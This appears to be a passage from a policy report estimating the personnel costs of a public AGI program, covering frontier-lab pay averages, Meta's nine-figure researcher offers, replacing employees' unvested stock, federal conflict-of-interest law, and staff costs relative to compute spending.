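The shares vesting each year were now worth almost $4.6 million, but Anthropic still recorded an expense of $250,000 a year. After 20 months, Ben had earned shares worth $7.6 million, for which Anthropic had recorded about $417,000 in expense. If he left, he would lose the remaining $10.7 million. The share price closed at $97.17 on the first day of trading, making the full grant worth $21.4 million.

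Ben could not spend all of this. Fore reported that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first trading day and another 35% after the company published its 2026 earnings. If these limits apply to vested shares, Ben could sell about $760,000 worth at the listing price on the first day, and another $2.7 million worth after the earnings were published if the price held. He would owe tax on his stock income.

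How much an employee's shares gained depended heavily on when they joined. Anthropic raised money again in September 2025 at a valuation of $183 billion, and a $1 million grant at that price would have grown to at most $8.2 million at the listing, before dilution. Someone who joined in October 2026 presumably received shares valued close to the listing price and gained little. Anthropic would have recorded the same $250,000 a year for all three people, even if they did the same job.

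The example depends on a share price that rose almost without interruption. If Anthropic had failed, Ben's shares might have been worth nothing, but the accounts would still have shown an expense of $250,000 for each year he worked. The recorded figure is a reasonable measure of what the lab offered when it hired him, before anyone knew what the shares would be worth, so it is the right basis for the average in the wage bill. The later gains belong in the separate term for replacing equity.

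### The range for the wage bill

For a program that hires at frontier-lab pay, a reasonable range is $1.3 million to $2 million per person a year, with a central estimate of $1.5 million. The lower end is Anthropic's recorded average, and the upper end is OpenAI's average with a generous allowance for cash pay. The central estimate is the average of the two labs weighted by staff numbers, using $1.85 million for OpenAI. Even the lower end is more than twice the €500,000 that CFG assumed for its European lab.

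The range fits a merger best, because the government would take on the same mix of staff that produced the averages. A lab of 3,000 to 5,000 people would have fewer salespeople and more guards. In the earlier example, a state version of Anthropic drops 1,200 commercial jobs and adds 300 guards. If the commercial staff cost $640,000 each and the guards $150,000, the wage bill falls by about 11%, but the average rises from $1.28 million to $1.38 million because most of the people who leave earn less than the average. The central estimate of $1.5 million includes some margin for this increase.

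A core team of 500 would cost more per person because it would consist almost entirely of researchers and engineers. At the three-to-one pay ratio, technical staff cost about $1.9 million each at Anthropic and $2.8 million at OpenAI, so $2 million to $3 million per person is a sensible range for the core team.

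## Nine-figure offers to individual researchers

In the summer of 2025, Meta began offering individual AI researchers pay packages worth $100 million or more, and in one reported case more than $1 billion. A public AGI program would probably need about 20 people at this level. At $50 million a year each, they would add roughly $1 billion to its annual wage bill.

### What Meta offered in 2025

Meta had fallen behind in AI, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was recruiting about 50 experts for a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs. The best-known figure for its offers comes from Sam Altman, chief executive of its competitor OpenAI, who said on his brother's podcast in June 2025 that Meta was offering many of his staff "like $100M signing bonuses, more than that comp per year" (Siegler, *$100M AI Signing Bonuses*). Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees that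 Altman was being dishonest and that the offers were not sign-on bonuses but "all these different things". Lucas Beyer, one of the recruits, called the story of $100 million signing bonuses "fake news", according to *Meta's Chief Technology Officer Says Sam Altman Is 'Being Dishonest'* (Shibu, 2025).

Bosworth disputed the form of the offers and how many people got them, but he didn't deny that some were that large. The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal both reported packages worth up to $100 million. The Information described cash bonuses of at least $10 million plus at least $10 million in stock each year. An offer of $20 million in cash and $20 million a year in stock for four years would be a $100 million package without a $100 million bonus.

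The annual cost of an offer depends on how it is paid out. A package of $100 million over four years costs $25 million a year, about what Bosworth earns. An offer like the ones Altman described, taken literally, would cost at least $500 million over the same period. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported that some offers could exceed $100 million in the first year alone, and cited Wired for a maximum of $300 million over four years. Few people can have received that much. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* counted at least 16 scientists and engineers hired by Meta from other companies, none of whom had been offered $300 million. It did report a $200 million package for Ruoming Pang, who came from Apple. For comparison, Fortune (2025) put median pay for a Meta research scientist at about $400,000 a year.

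Matt Deitke's case is better documented. Deitke was 24 and had recently co-founded a startup, Vercept, when Zuckerberg called him. Meta offered him about $125 million in stock and cash over four years, then doubled the offer when he refused, and he accepted, according to a New York Times article republished in The Star as *AI researchers are negotiating US$250mil pay packages. Just like NBA stars* (2025). The Times's sources were two people close to the talks, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Whiz Kid Turned Down $125 Million From Meta*. Deitke has confirmed that Zuckerberg contacted him and that an offer followed, but the remark Benzinga quoted doesn't include an amount. Newser's *Bidding Wars for AI's Top Talent Would Make an NBA Star Blush* reports that up to $100 million of the $250 million may have been due in the first year. If the full $100 million was, the other three years would average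 $50 million.

The largest reported offer is also the most disputed. Meta tried to buy Thinking Machines Lab, a startup founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati. When she declined, Mark Zuckerberg approached more than a dozen of its roughly 50 employees. Jin and Hagey (2025) reported in *Thanks for Your $1 Billion Job Offer, Mark Zuckerberg. I'm Gonna Pass* that he offered a co-founder, Andrew Tulloch, a $1 billion package that could have reached $1.5 billion over at least six years with top bonuses and extraordinary stock performance. Tulloch refused, and none of his colleagues left either. A Meta spokesman called the description "inaccurate and ridiculous" and said that any package depended on the share price rising, but he conceded that Meta had made "one sizeable offer" at the startup (TechRepublic, *Meta's Reported Billion-Dollar AI Poaching Attempt Failed*, 2025).

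| Recipient | Reported value | Cost per year | Outcome | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some OpenAI researchers | About $100 million | $25 million, if over four years | At least 10 OpenAI staff joined Meta, on terms that are mostly unknown | Altman on the record and several newspapers; Meta disputes the form |
| Ruoming Pang | $200 million | $50 million, if over four years | Accepted | Press report |
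| Matt Deitke | Up to $250 million over four years | $62.5 million | Accepted | Two unnamed people |
| Andrew Tulloch, mid-2025 | $1 billion, at most $1.5 billion, over at least six years | At most $167–250 million | Refused | Unnamed people; Meta disputes it |
| Andrew Tulloch, October 2025 | Undisclosed | Unknown | Accepted, left after 11 months | No figure |

Most of the people Meta contacted stayed where they were. Jin and Hagey counted more than 100 approaches to OpenAI employees and at least 10 hires by August 2025, along with at least two hires from Anthropic. Not every approach led to an offer, so the refusal rate is unclear. Some who refused had reasons other than money.

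### Who left, and the market in late 2026

Tulloch joined Meta in October 2025 and later moved to Anthropic. He left Meta in September 2026, after waiting for it to launch its Muse assistant, according to Albergotti (2026) in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*.

Tulloch turned down a package worth more than $1 billion and joined Meta months later for an undisclosed amount, according to 杨 (2026), *Meta 明星 AI 研究员安德鲁 · 塔洛克宣布离职*, a Chinese summary of The Wall Street Journal's reporting. Several accounts, including Kabir's, merge the two offers and describe him as leaving after one year on the billion-dollar package. There is no good evidence that anyone has worked under a billion-dollar contract of this kind. Even if Tulloch had accepted $1 billion paid in equal monthly installments over six years, he would have earned about $153 million by the time he left.

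Meta released competitive models in 2026 but had trouble keeping researchers. *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, cites data showing that Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. The same data put researchers' median tenure at Anthropic at 0.8 years, which rapid hiring alone can explain. Anthropic's research staff grew by about 150%. If it hired the new researchers at a steady pace over one year and nobody left, the median would be 0.83 years.

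Senior researchers have continued to move between labs. Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines on July 27, 2026, and news came out two days later that she was joining OpenAI to lead research on AI that improves itself (新智元 (2026), *Anthropic CEO急了*). John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for protein structure prediction, left Google for Anthropic in June. Luke Metz went from Thinking Machines back to OpenAI and then, in August, to Meta (Fried (2026), *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*). Their pay is mostly unknown, so the 2025 packages are still the best guide to what such researchers cost.

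Pay in China is much lower. Annual packages for elite specialists there reach 20 million yuan, or about $2.8 million, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). 智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, based partly on interviews with recruiters, describes a higher tier in which a handful of people at each company earn more than 100 million yuan, or about $14 million. That threshold is still less than a quarter of Deitke's yearly average. The work is much the same in both countries, so the difference must come largely from who is bidding.

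### Why a firm pays this much

A good idea for training a model applies to all of a lab's training compute. If a lab spends $50 billion a year on compute and one researcher finds a way to do the same work with 1% less, the idea is worth $500 million a year. At a lab that spends $500 million, the same idea is worth $5 million. This is why top researchers' pay can grow with the compute they direct, even if they are no more talented than before.

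The lab has to decide on the offer before it knows whether the person will have such an idea. Let *C* be the yearly compute budget, *s* the share that the idea saves, *p* the probability that the recruit finds it in a given year when no colleague would have, and *t* the number of years before the lab would have learned of it anyway. The expected value of a year's work is then:

*C* × *s* × *p* × *t*

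With a $50 billion budget, a 1% saving, a one-in-four chance and a head start of six months, the expected saving is $62.5 million, which happens to equal Deitke's average yearly pay. The probability and the head start are invented, and small changes in them would make the package look either overpriced or cheap. The calculation also assumes that the lab has a good use for the compute it saves, because it has usually paid for the chips already and can run more experiments on them but not get its money back.

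Meta plans to spend more than $600 billion in the United States over three years, according to MediaPost's *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts* (2026). That is about $200 billion a year, so a researcher who costs $62.5 million would cover that cost by making the spending just 0.03% more efficient. Tulloch's new job at Anthropic fits this reasoning, since he will work on making training and the handling of users' requests more efficient, according to InternetUA's *Зірковий дослідник ШІ залишає Meta та переходить до Anthropic* (2026). However, labs don't publish how much compute each researcher has saved them, so outsiders can't check whether the pay was worth it.

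The value of a researcher's ideas sets only the upper limit on pay. Suppose a researcher is worth $500 million a year to one lab and $100 million to another because their compute budgets differ. The first lab can win with an offer slightly above $100 million and keep most of the value. Pay therefore depends on what the second-highest bidder would offer, and it jumps when another rich company enters the market, as Meta did in 2025.

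Three other motives may have raised the offers further.

Companies may pay to keep a researcher away from a rival. 宁 argues that buyers focus on how much they would lose if a competitor hired the person, rather than on how much the person will produce. Researchers know what Chinese engineers call a "recipe": the data mix, model size, training steps and what failed. 智能涌现 gives the example of Zhou Chang, who moved from Alibaba to ByteDance in 2024 and soon helped it catch up in models that handle images and video. But the advantage doesn't last if the person moves again. Tulloch left Meta for Anthropic after 11 months and took whatever he had learned about training with him.

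A company may also hire a leader to get a team. More than 20 OpenAI colleagues had followed Murati to her startup. Meta invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI to bring in its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, and some of his staff, though that sum isn't pay because Meta received a stake in return. The prospect of gaining a team doesn't explain Deitke's package, since a 24-year-old with a new startup is unlikely to have had a large following.

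The third motive is that Meta could pay largely in highly valued stock. When the bidding began, its shares were worth more than $1.8 trillion, and $250 million was about 0.014% of that. If investors thought a recruit made the company even slightly more likely to catch up, the rise in its market value could exceed the cost. Paying in stock dilutes other shareholders but requires no cash up front. It also makes the reported totals uncertain. The $500 million difference between the two figures for Tulloch came from bonuses and possible share-price gains.

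A state shares only some of these motives. Like a company, it would benefit from saving compute. In Berg and Ho's Manhattan-sized project, which spends $122 billion a year, a 1% saving would be worth $1.2 billion. In CFG's European plan, which spends about €9 billion a year on everything except staff, it would be worth at most €90 million, and a package of $50 million a year would be much harder to justify. The state might also want leaders who bring a team. It would gain less from denying a researcher to a domestic rival, because a US program that hires from OpenAI weakens an American lab. It would also have to pay in cash.

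Offers this large may not last, because they depend on the cash of a few buyers, as 宁 points out. The four largest cloud companies plan to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, and Amazon's share is about to exceed its operating cash flow. If this spending fell, a program that began recruiting in 2028 might face much lower competing offers.

### The highest-paid hundred

Paying 100 people $50 million a year each would cost $5 billion a year. That is almost three quarters of what Anthropic spends annually on its whole staff, at its rate in the third quarter of 2026.

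The table shows the extra cost for the three program sizes, using average packages of $2.5 million for the core team and $1.5 million for the others. Replacing an average package with a $50 million one adds $47.5 million for the core team and $48.5 million for the others.

| Program | Bill without large packages | Extra cost of 10 | Extra cost of 20 | Extra cost of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core team of 500 | $1.25 billion | $0.48 billion (38%) | $0.95 billion (76%) | $4.75 billion (380%) |
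| Lab of 4,000 | $6 billion | $0.49 billion (8%) | $0.97 billion (16%) | $4.85 billion (81%) |
| Merger of 15,000 | $22.5 billion | $0.49 billion (2%) | $0.97 billion (4%) | $4.85 billion (22%) |

The merger row probably overstates the cost. A government that took over several labs would inherit their best-paid researchers, whose pay is already included in the labs' averages. It would need new packages only for people it had to persuade to stay.

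If ten recruits had contracts like Deitke's, with $100 million each due in the first year, the program would pay them $1 billion that year and $500 million in each of the next three years.

### How many a state would need

A program doesn't need every star, because some of them do the same work. In 2016 OpenAI tried to hire Tulloch, who was earning $800,000 a year at Facebook, when its standard offer was a $175,000 salary and a $125,000 bonus. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman wrote that Tulloch was worried about the pay cut. Tulloch didn't join until seven years later, after OpenAI had built ChatGPT and started the current AI boom without him. Safe Superintelligence, the startup of another OpenAI co-founder, Ilya Sutskever, hires mostly little-known people whom he can train.

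Rough figures from China suggest that a lab uses tens of leaders rather than hundreds. A recruiter told 智能涌现 that only about 200 people in China could lead a large-scale pretraining effort, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. According to ChinaTechNews, about a dozen Chinese companies can still afford to do this work at scale. That is about 17 people per company. Another recruiter said that each large company had 10 to 20 people earning more than 10 million yuan a year. The headcounts are recruiters' impressions, and American labs are larger.

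The case for a larger number is that leaders attract other researchers. A former recruiter for Google DeepMind told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that a big name can do this much as a star quarterback attracts players. A new public lab would need this more than OpenAI does, because it would have no track record. If each of 20 leaders brought in five good people who would otherwise have refused, the leaders' packages would come to about $10 million for each of the 100 people they helped recruit.

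Meta's experience suggests that imitating it would be unwise, though. It had famous researchers, but its research staff still shrank slightly in the year covered by 宁's figures. The same recruiter warned against having only a "trophy case of researchers" and stressed that a team has to work well together.

Large packages also affect the pay of people who don't receive them. Researchers share their offers in group chats, as Newser noted, so a package would not stay secret for long. If 20 packages led the program to raise pay by a fifth for 500 other senior researchers who cost $2.5 million each a year, the raises would add $250 million a year, about a quarter of what the packages cost. Some of this pressure exists whatever the state does. Axios argued in July 2025 that even moderately talented AI specialists could expect to earn tens of millions of dollars, which makes it harder to recruit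 them into government.

For a lab of 4,000, 20 packages at $50 million a year is a reasonable central estimate. This raises the bill from $6 billion to about $7 billion, or $7.2 billion with the raises for other senior staff. Ten packages might be enough if the program recruited one respected leader early and let that person choose the others. A hundred packages would make sense only if the government tried to outbid the companies for nearly every well-known researcher. The companies would probably then raise their own offers.

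## What a state would pay in place of company stock

For a lab of 4,000 people, replacing company stock would add roughly $0.5 billion a year to the wage bill during the first four years. Stock makes up about two thirds of Anthropic's personnel cost, or $830,000 per employee a year, and a government agency cannot offer any. The central estimate of $1.5 million per person already covers new grants, so the extra cost comes from replacing older grants that have since risen in value.

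### What a researcher gives up by leaving

A researcher who resigns loses any unvested shares, so the date of leaving determines how much stock they keep. Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic over safety concerns after four months, two months before any of his stock would have vested, according to *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026). He left with no Anthropic stock, though he still had equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. After a first waiting period like this one, awards usually vest in small steps.

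Companies often grant new stock awards before the old ones run out, so that employees always have something to lose by leaving. A researcher who leaves with one year left on a four-year award therefore gives up the next award as well as the remaining year.

The chance of further gains is harder to price. The growth in Ben's grant can't happen again on the same scale, though a colleague who watched it may expect something similar. Another 24-fold rise from $1.5 trillion would make Anthropic worth $36 trillion, more than the United States produces in a year.

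A recruit also has to trust the government to keep its offer open. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the Commerce Department chose someone else to head its AI testing center after it had begun onboarding Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher. Someone who had resigned from a lab for such a job could not get their unvested shares back. A public program would probably have to guarantee the buyout from the day the recruit resigns.

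### The price of a $4 million award

Suppose Clara, a researcher at a listed lab, has unvested shares worth $4 million at today's price, and a quarter of them vest at the end of each of the next four years. The amount is realistic for Anthropic, where the median holding was around $10 million at the listing. The median employee would lose $4 million by leaving if 40% of that holding were still unvested.

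The cash that Clara would accept instead depends on how fast she expects the share price to grow each year (*g*) and on how much of the expected value she would give up for certainty (*h*). If she would trade an even chance of $2 million or nothing for $700,000 in cash, *h* is 30%. The cash that replaces the shares vesting in year *k* is then:

$1 million × (1 + *g*)ᵏ × (1 − *h*)

If the state paid everything on the day she joined, it could pay somewhat less, because she would have the money sooner. The table uses a 4% interest rate to calculate the reduction.

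| Clara's attitude | Expected growth per year | Discount for risk | Buyout on joining | Same value in four equal yearly payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0% | 30% | $2.5 million | $0.7 million |
| Moderate | 15% | 30% | $3.6 million | $1.0 million |
| Optimistic | 40% | 10% | $8.0 million | $2.2 million |

A state may be able to pay Clara less in cash than her stock's face value because she bears more risk than an ordinary investor. An investor can own shares in hundreds of companies, but Clara's salary and most of her savings depend on one company, and she can't sell her unvested stock. She may be glad to accept $2.5 million in cash even if the stock's face value is higher.

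In the optimistic case, she thinks the market has priced the company far too low, and the state would have to pay her twice the face value of her stock. People who think this way are also more likely to have stayed at the lab. A cash offer will tend to attract those who doubt their employer's prospects, which helps the budget but may not bring in the researchers the program most needs.

A listed share price lets the state limit this cost. On the day Clara joins, the state could buy $4 million of the lab's shares and pay her their value on the original vesting dates. She would receive what she would have received by staying, and the state would never spend more than $4 million, however optimistic she was about the shares. But this would give a government researcher a large personal stake in a private AI company, which federal ethics law makes very hard to manage.

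Any buyout paid on joining also needs a repayment clause. Otherwise Clara could take the money and return to a lab a month later.

### After the Anthropic listing

The listing gave employees a volatile market price for their shares. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 17, estimated a price of $70 to $78 a share. The company sold the shares at $83. They opened at $111.50 and ended that week at $88.30, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). By December 4 they were about 45% above the offer price, or roughly $120, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026).

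If Clara's award had been worth $4 million at the offer price, it would have been worth $5.4 million at the opening, $4.3 million at the end of the week and $5.8 million on December 4. A state that based its offer on a single day's price could be wrong by more than $1 million, so it should use an average over a month or more.

Employees can accept lower pay more easily once they can sell their shares. Someone with $10 million in stock may need a high salary to buy a house until they can sell $2 million of it. On the day of the listing, Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raised the possibility that many employees would leave.

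It is too early to tell, because most of the shares are still under lock-up, an agreement not to sell before certain dates. Up to 315 million shares held by staff, former staff and non-founder directors could be sold from the first trading day. MarketWatch listed four more releases between December 15 and February 2, which bring the total to about 1.6 billion shares, and another that frees a further 1.7 billion after the company reports its 2026 earnings. The later releases aren't limited to employees' shares. Even so, a recruiter would probably find more people who could afford a pay cut in the spring of 2027 than in December 2026.

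The same wealth raises the cost of using money to keep people. A $1 million bonus is 20 times the savings of someone with $50,000, but only a tenth of a $10 million holding. Labs and a public program would both have to offer the wealthier person more money, or something other than money, to change their mind.

A fall in the share price would reverse some of this. Shares in the chip company Cerebras dropped sharply in the six months after it listed, which hurt employees who had held on to them (The Information, *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees*). If Anthropic's share price halved, Clara's $4 million would become $2 million, and hiring her would cost much less. But a state that had already paid her $3.6 million would have overpaid.

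### Shares that recruits already own

A state that buys out unvested stock must still decide what to do about vested shares. A federal criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. 208, bars executive branch employees from participating personally and substantially in a particular government matter that affects their own finances, according to the Office of Government Ethics' *18 U.S.C. § 208* (1994). The ban also covers the interests of a spouse, a minor child, a business partner or a company with which the employee is negotiating for a job, according to PolicyRisk's *§208 Acts affecting a personal financial interest*.

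An official with $6 million in Anthropic stock could not take part in deciding whether Anthropic or OpenAI gets a contract. It is less clear whether the official could write training code for a public competitor to both companies, because the law targets specific matters such as contracts, claims and investigations. An ethics lawyer would have to decide whether that work is allowed, probably more than once.

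An employee in this position can step aside, ask for a waiver or sell. Stepping aside makes little sense for a research leader whom the government hired to make these decisions. The official who appointed the employee can grant a waiver in advance, after full disclosure, but would have to find that the interest is too small to affect the employee's work, which is hard to say of $6 million. Most senior recruits would therefore have to sell, and those whose shares are still under lock-up would have to keep out of the affected decisions until they could sell.

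Another law, 26 U.S.C. 1043, lets employees defer tax on the gain from a sale if they reinvest the proceeds within 60 days in US government bonds or approved diversified funds. They must get a certificate from the Office of Government Ethics before selling, as FindLaw explains. Spouses and minor children can qualify too, according to CustomsMobile's *Sale of property to comply with conflict-of-interest requirements*.

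Suppose the shares cost the official $1 million for tax purposes and sell for $6 million. At the top federal rate of 23.8%, the tax on the $5 million gain is about $1.2 million. If money earns 5% a year, paying that tax ten years later saves the official the equivalent of about $460,000 today.

The relief is worth much less to recent hires. Restricted stock units are promises of shares, and employees normally owe income tax on the shares' full value when they receive them. If they sell soon afterward, they have hardly any gain to defer. According to Athena Tax's *Sale of property to comply with conflict-of-interest requirements*, the deferral also excludes "special government employees", who work for the government for a limited number of days a year. Section 208 does apply to them, according to the text in NIH's *§208. Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (2009). A lab researcher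 who advised the program for a few months could therefore face the conflict rule without the tax relief.

A lab or a wealthy donor can't make up the difference in pay, because 18 U.S.C. 209 makes it a crime for a private party to supplement an official's government salary and for the official to accept the money. But the Supreme Court ruled that section 209 does not cover payments made before the recipient becomes a government employee, as recorded in the Office of Government Ethics' *Crandon v. U.S* (1990). The case concerned a total of $485,000 that Boeing paid in the early 1980s to five employees who were about to take senior Defense Department jobs. Boeing had made at least 21 such payments since 1962, partly to cut all financial ties with the people leaving, according to vLex's *US v. Boeing Co*.

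A lab could therefore let Clara's $4 million vest before her first day in government, but it would have little reason to do so for a rival program. If an official has received an unusual payment of more than $10,000 from a former employer, federal ethics regulations also bar her for two years from working on matters involving that employer. This restriction would make Clara much less useful if her lab were one of the program's main contractors.

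The Trump administration has avoided buyouts in a smaller program, the US Tech Force, which brings early-career engineers and private-sector managers into government. The managers take leave from their companies and don't have to sell their stock, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin launches US Tech Force to recruit temporary workers* (2025). The Justice Department has since agreed that recruits on leave may keep their unvested stock units, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026). The Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force* lists OpenAI, Meta and xAI among roughly thirty partner companies.

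Cynthia Brown, an ethics lawyer at the watchdog group CREW, objected that these recruits may still be beholden to an outside employer. Scott Kupor, the federal personnel chief, said at the launch that his office had worked through the conflict issues, but by April he would not rule out a risk of conflicts (Rogelberg (2026), in *The Trump administration is blurring the public and private sector workforce*). The objection would be much stronger for an AGI program, because staff on leave from a company would be competing with that company and would later return to it with whatever they had learned.

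Most of these problems depend on the program's legal form. Sections 208 and 209 apply to government officials, so they would not directly bind researchers employed by a contractor-operated laboratory, although the contract could impose similar rules.

### Substitutes for stock

The simplest substitute is a retention bonus. The state could pay Clara $1 million at the end of each year she stays, which matches the moderate case. The bonus would not depend on the program's success. People might also leave the day after an annual payment, so quarterly payments would work better. The usual federal retention incentive is limited to 25% of basic pay, or $50,000 on a $200,000 salary, so a bonus of this size would need a new law. The state would also need to set the money aside at the start, because otherwise the fourth year's payments would depend on a Congress that voters had not yet elected.

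Prizes for milestones would restore some of the link between pay and success. If the program promised $400 million for matching the best private model, each of its 4,000 employees could receive $100,000. But staff might then train the model for the test or skip safety work to reach the target sooner. Coxon told Mills he worried about private labs because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners", and a prize with a deadline would create the same pressure. Federal prize competitions also exclude government employees acting in their official role, so Congress would have to create a separate scheme.

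US law already entitles federal employees to royalties on their inventions. Under 15 U.S.C. 3710c, an inventor receives at least the first $2,000 of the agency's licensing income from the invention and at least 15% of the rest. The law has long capped these payments at $150,000 a year per person unless the president approves more. At the minimum rate, a sole inventor would reach the cap once the invention earned the agency about $989,000 a year. The cap is less than a fifth of Anthropic's average stock cost per employee.

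Royalties also suit this purpose poorly because they reward only inventions that outsiders pay to use. An idea that saved a Manhattan-sized program 1% of its compute would earn no royalties if it were kept secret. Labs usually keep such methods secret, and a government racing another country would too.

A broader version would give every employee units that track the program's licensing revenue. If the units paid out 10% of revenue, the program would need $33 billion in annual revenue to match Anthropic's stock cost for 4,000 people, about $3.3 billion a year. Kabir reported that Anthropic took in $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so the program would have to become one of the largest AI businesses in the world. The units would also give staff a reason to favor early release and wide sales. Such units might suit a civilian program that licenses its models, but a secret program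 would have no revenue to share.

Shares in a state-owned company come closest to what the labs offer. The government would sell a minority of the company to private investors, who would set a price and buy shares from employees. If the company were worth $100 billion, annual grants of $3.3 billion would each give staff about 3.3% of it. But the government would also decide the company's budget, customers and goals, and investors would pay little for a company that might have to give its best model away or keep it secret. If nobody outside could buy the shares, the state would have to buy them back at a price it had largely determined itself, and employees might reasonably treat them as a deferred bonus.

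Public stakes in private labs could in principle be another source of equity-like pay. In June 2026, US officials were discussing a plan for OpenAI to donate shares to the government, and Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a 50% public stake in companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic (Deutscher 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*). A month later, Sam Altman was suggesting that leading AI companies give 5% of their equity to US sovereign funds (Moon 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*).

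At the listing price, 5% of Anthropic would be worth $75 billion, enough to cover $3.3 billion a year for more than 20 years if the price stayed flat. But the June discussions were about sharing the returns with American households, so researchers would be competing with the public for that money. Staff who held part of such a fund would also gain when the private labs beat the public program, which could again create a conflict of interest under section 208. It would be safer to sell some of the shares and pay ordinary cash bonuses from the proceeds.

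### The cost for the whole program

Suppose 1,000 of a lab's 4,000 employees come from frontier labs with awards like Clara's, and their old employers recorded those awards at half of today's price. The average personnel cost then already covers $500,000 a year of each award. In the moderate case, the state would have to add another $500,000 a year per person, or $0.5 billion a year in total. The cautious case would add $0.2 billion a year and the optimistic one $1.7 billion. The moderate case brings the bill to $7.7 billion, including the $7.2 billion for average pay, 20 very large packages and raises for senior staff. The extra payments would end after four years, when the old awards would have vested anyway.

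The increase would be proportionally larger for a core team. If all 500 members had awards twice as large as Clara's, the moderate case would also add $0.5 billion a year, but to a starting bill of only $1.25 billion.

In a merger, the cost depends on whether the government leaves the employees' stock in place. Anthropic's employees held about $232 billion in stock and options at the listing. If 40% of that was unvested and a takeover canceled it, replacing it at face value would cost $93 billion, or $23 billion a year for four years. That is slightly more than the $22.5 billion a year it would cost to pay a merged staff of 15,000 at the average rate, and it covers only Anthropic's employees.

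## The wage bill compared with the compute bill

Employing 5,300 people at Anthropic's average cost per employee would take about $6.8 billion a year. That is 5.6% of the $122 billion a year for Berg and Ho's Manhattan-sized project and 2.8% of the $244 billion a year for their Apollo-sized one. Paying 3,000 people at the same average would take more than a quarter of the budget in CFG's much smaller European plan. Losing staff could still cost a program far more than their pay, depending on how well compute can replace them.

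### What the labs spend

OpenAI's costs rose from $12.5 billion in 2024 to $34 billion in 2025. Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* takes these figures from audited accounts, which the Financial Times verified. Of the 2025 total, $19.18 billion went to research and development, $7.5 billion to cost of revenue (mostly running models for customers), $5.73 billion to sales and marketing, and $1.57 billion to administration.

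About half of the total, $17.2 billion, went to Microsoft, OpenAI's main cloud provider. OpenAI recorded $10.59 billion of that as research and development, which Zitron thinks most likely paid for training models, and $6.05 billion as cost of revenue.

Zitron did not report staff costs. OpenAI's projected stock pay of about $6 billion equals 18% of the $34 billion. Adding cash costs, assumed earlier to be $240,000 to $450,000 for each of 4,000 employees, brings the staff cost to between $7.0 billion and $7.8 billion, or 21% to 23% of the total. OpenAI therefore spent a little over 40 cents on staff for every dollar it paid Microsoft. It also rented compute from other companies, so the ratio of staff costs to all compute costs was lower.

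A public AGI program would have few customers, so OpenAI's research budget is a closer comparison than its total costs. Microsoft received $10.59 billion of that budget, which left $8.59 billion for everything else, so staff can't have taken more than 45%. Assuming three quarters of OpenAI's staff costs were for research, staff took 27% to 31% of the research budget.

Staff made up a lower share of costs in Anthropic's accounts, at just under 10% in the third quarter of 2026. Employees cost $1.7 billion that quarter, out of total operating expenses of $17.5 billion, according to Nolan. That total agrees with the revenue and loss in the amended filing. Stock made up $1.07 billion of the staff cost, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports Negative 3% GAAP Margin After Stock Compensation and Related Expenses* (2026), close to the earlier estimate of $1.11 billion.

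Compute cost Anthropic 58% of its revenue that quarter, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026). That is $9.8 billion, so Anthropic spent 17 cents on staff for every dollar of compute.

Personnel's share of total costs had been almost twice as high a few months earlier. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $3.152 billion on personnel and $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes. Rijo put revenue for the same period at $16.286 billion and the operating loss at $693 million, which implies total costs of about $17.0 billion, of which personnel made up 19%.

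Staff costs in the third quarter were about 8% above the quarterly average for the first half, while compute costs more than doubled. Part of the increase in compute costs may be temporary, because Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute at short notice and paid much more for it than under its long-term contracts. The donation charges also raised total costs by almost $2 billion. Without those charges, and with the short-term compute at half price (a hypothetical discount), staff would have made up 13% of costs.

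The first-half figures also suggest that $1.28 million is a low estimate of the cost per employee. If Anthropic's staff grew at a steady pace from the end of 2024, it averaged about 4,050 people in the first half of 2026, and the annualized cost per employee was about $1.55 million. That is close to the central estimate of $1.5 million for a public program.

### How the staff share has changed

The best older figures cover single models rather than whole companies. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated the full development cost of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4, Meta's OPT-175B and Google's Gemini Ultra. Pay for researchers, engineers and their managers made up 29% to 49% of that cost with equity included, and roughly a fifth to a third without it.

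The staff cost estimate multiplies the number of contributors listed for each model by the time each person probably spent on it and by typical pay. For most models, it assumes that the median contributor spent 20% of a full-time job on the project. Median pay was $330,000 a year, including equity, benefits and taxes. The compute estimate includes experiments and failed attempts as well as the final training run, and charges each model only for the value its chips lost while in use.

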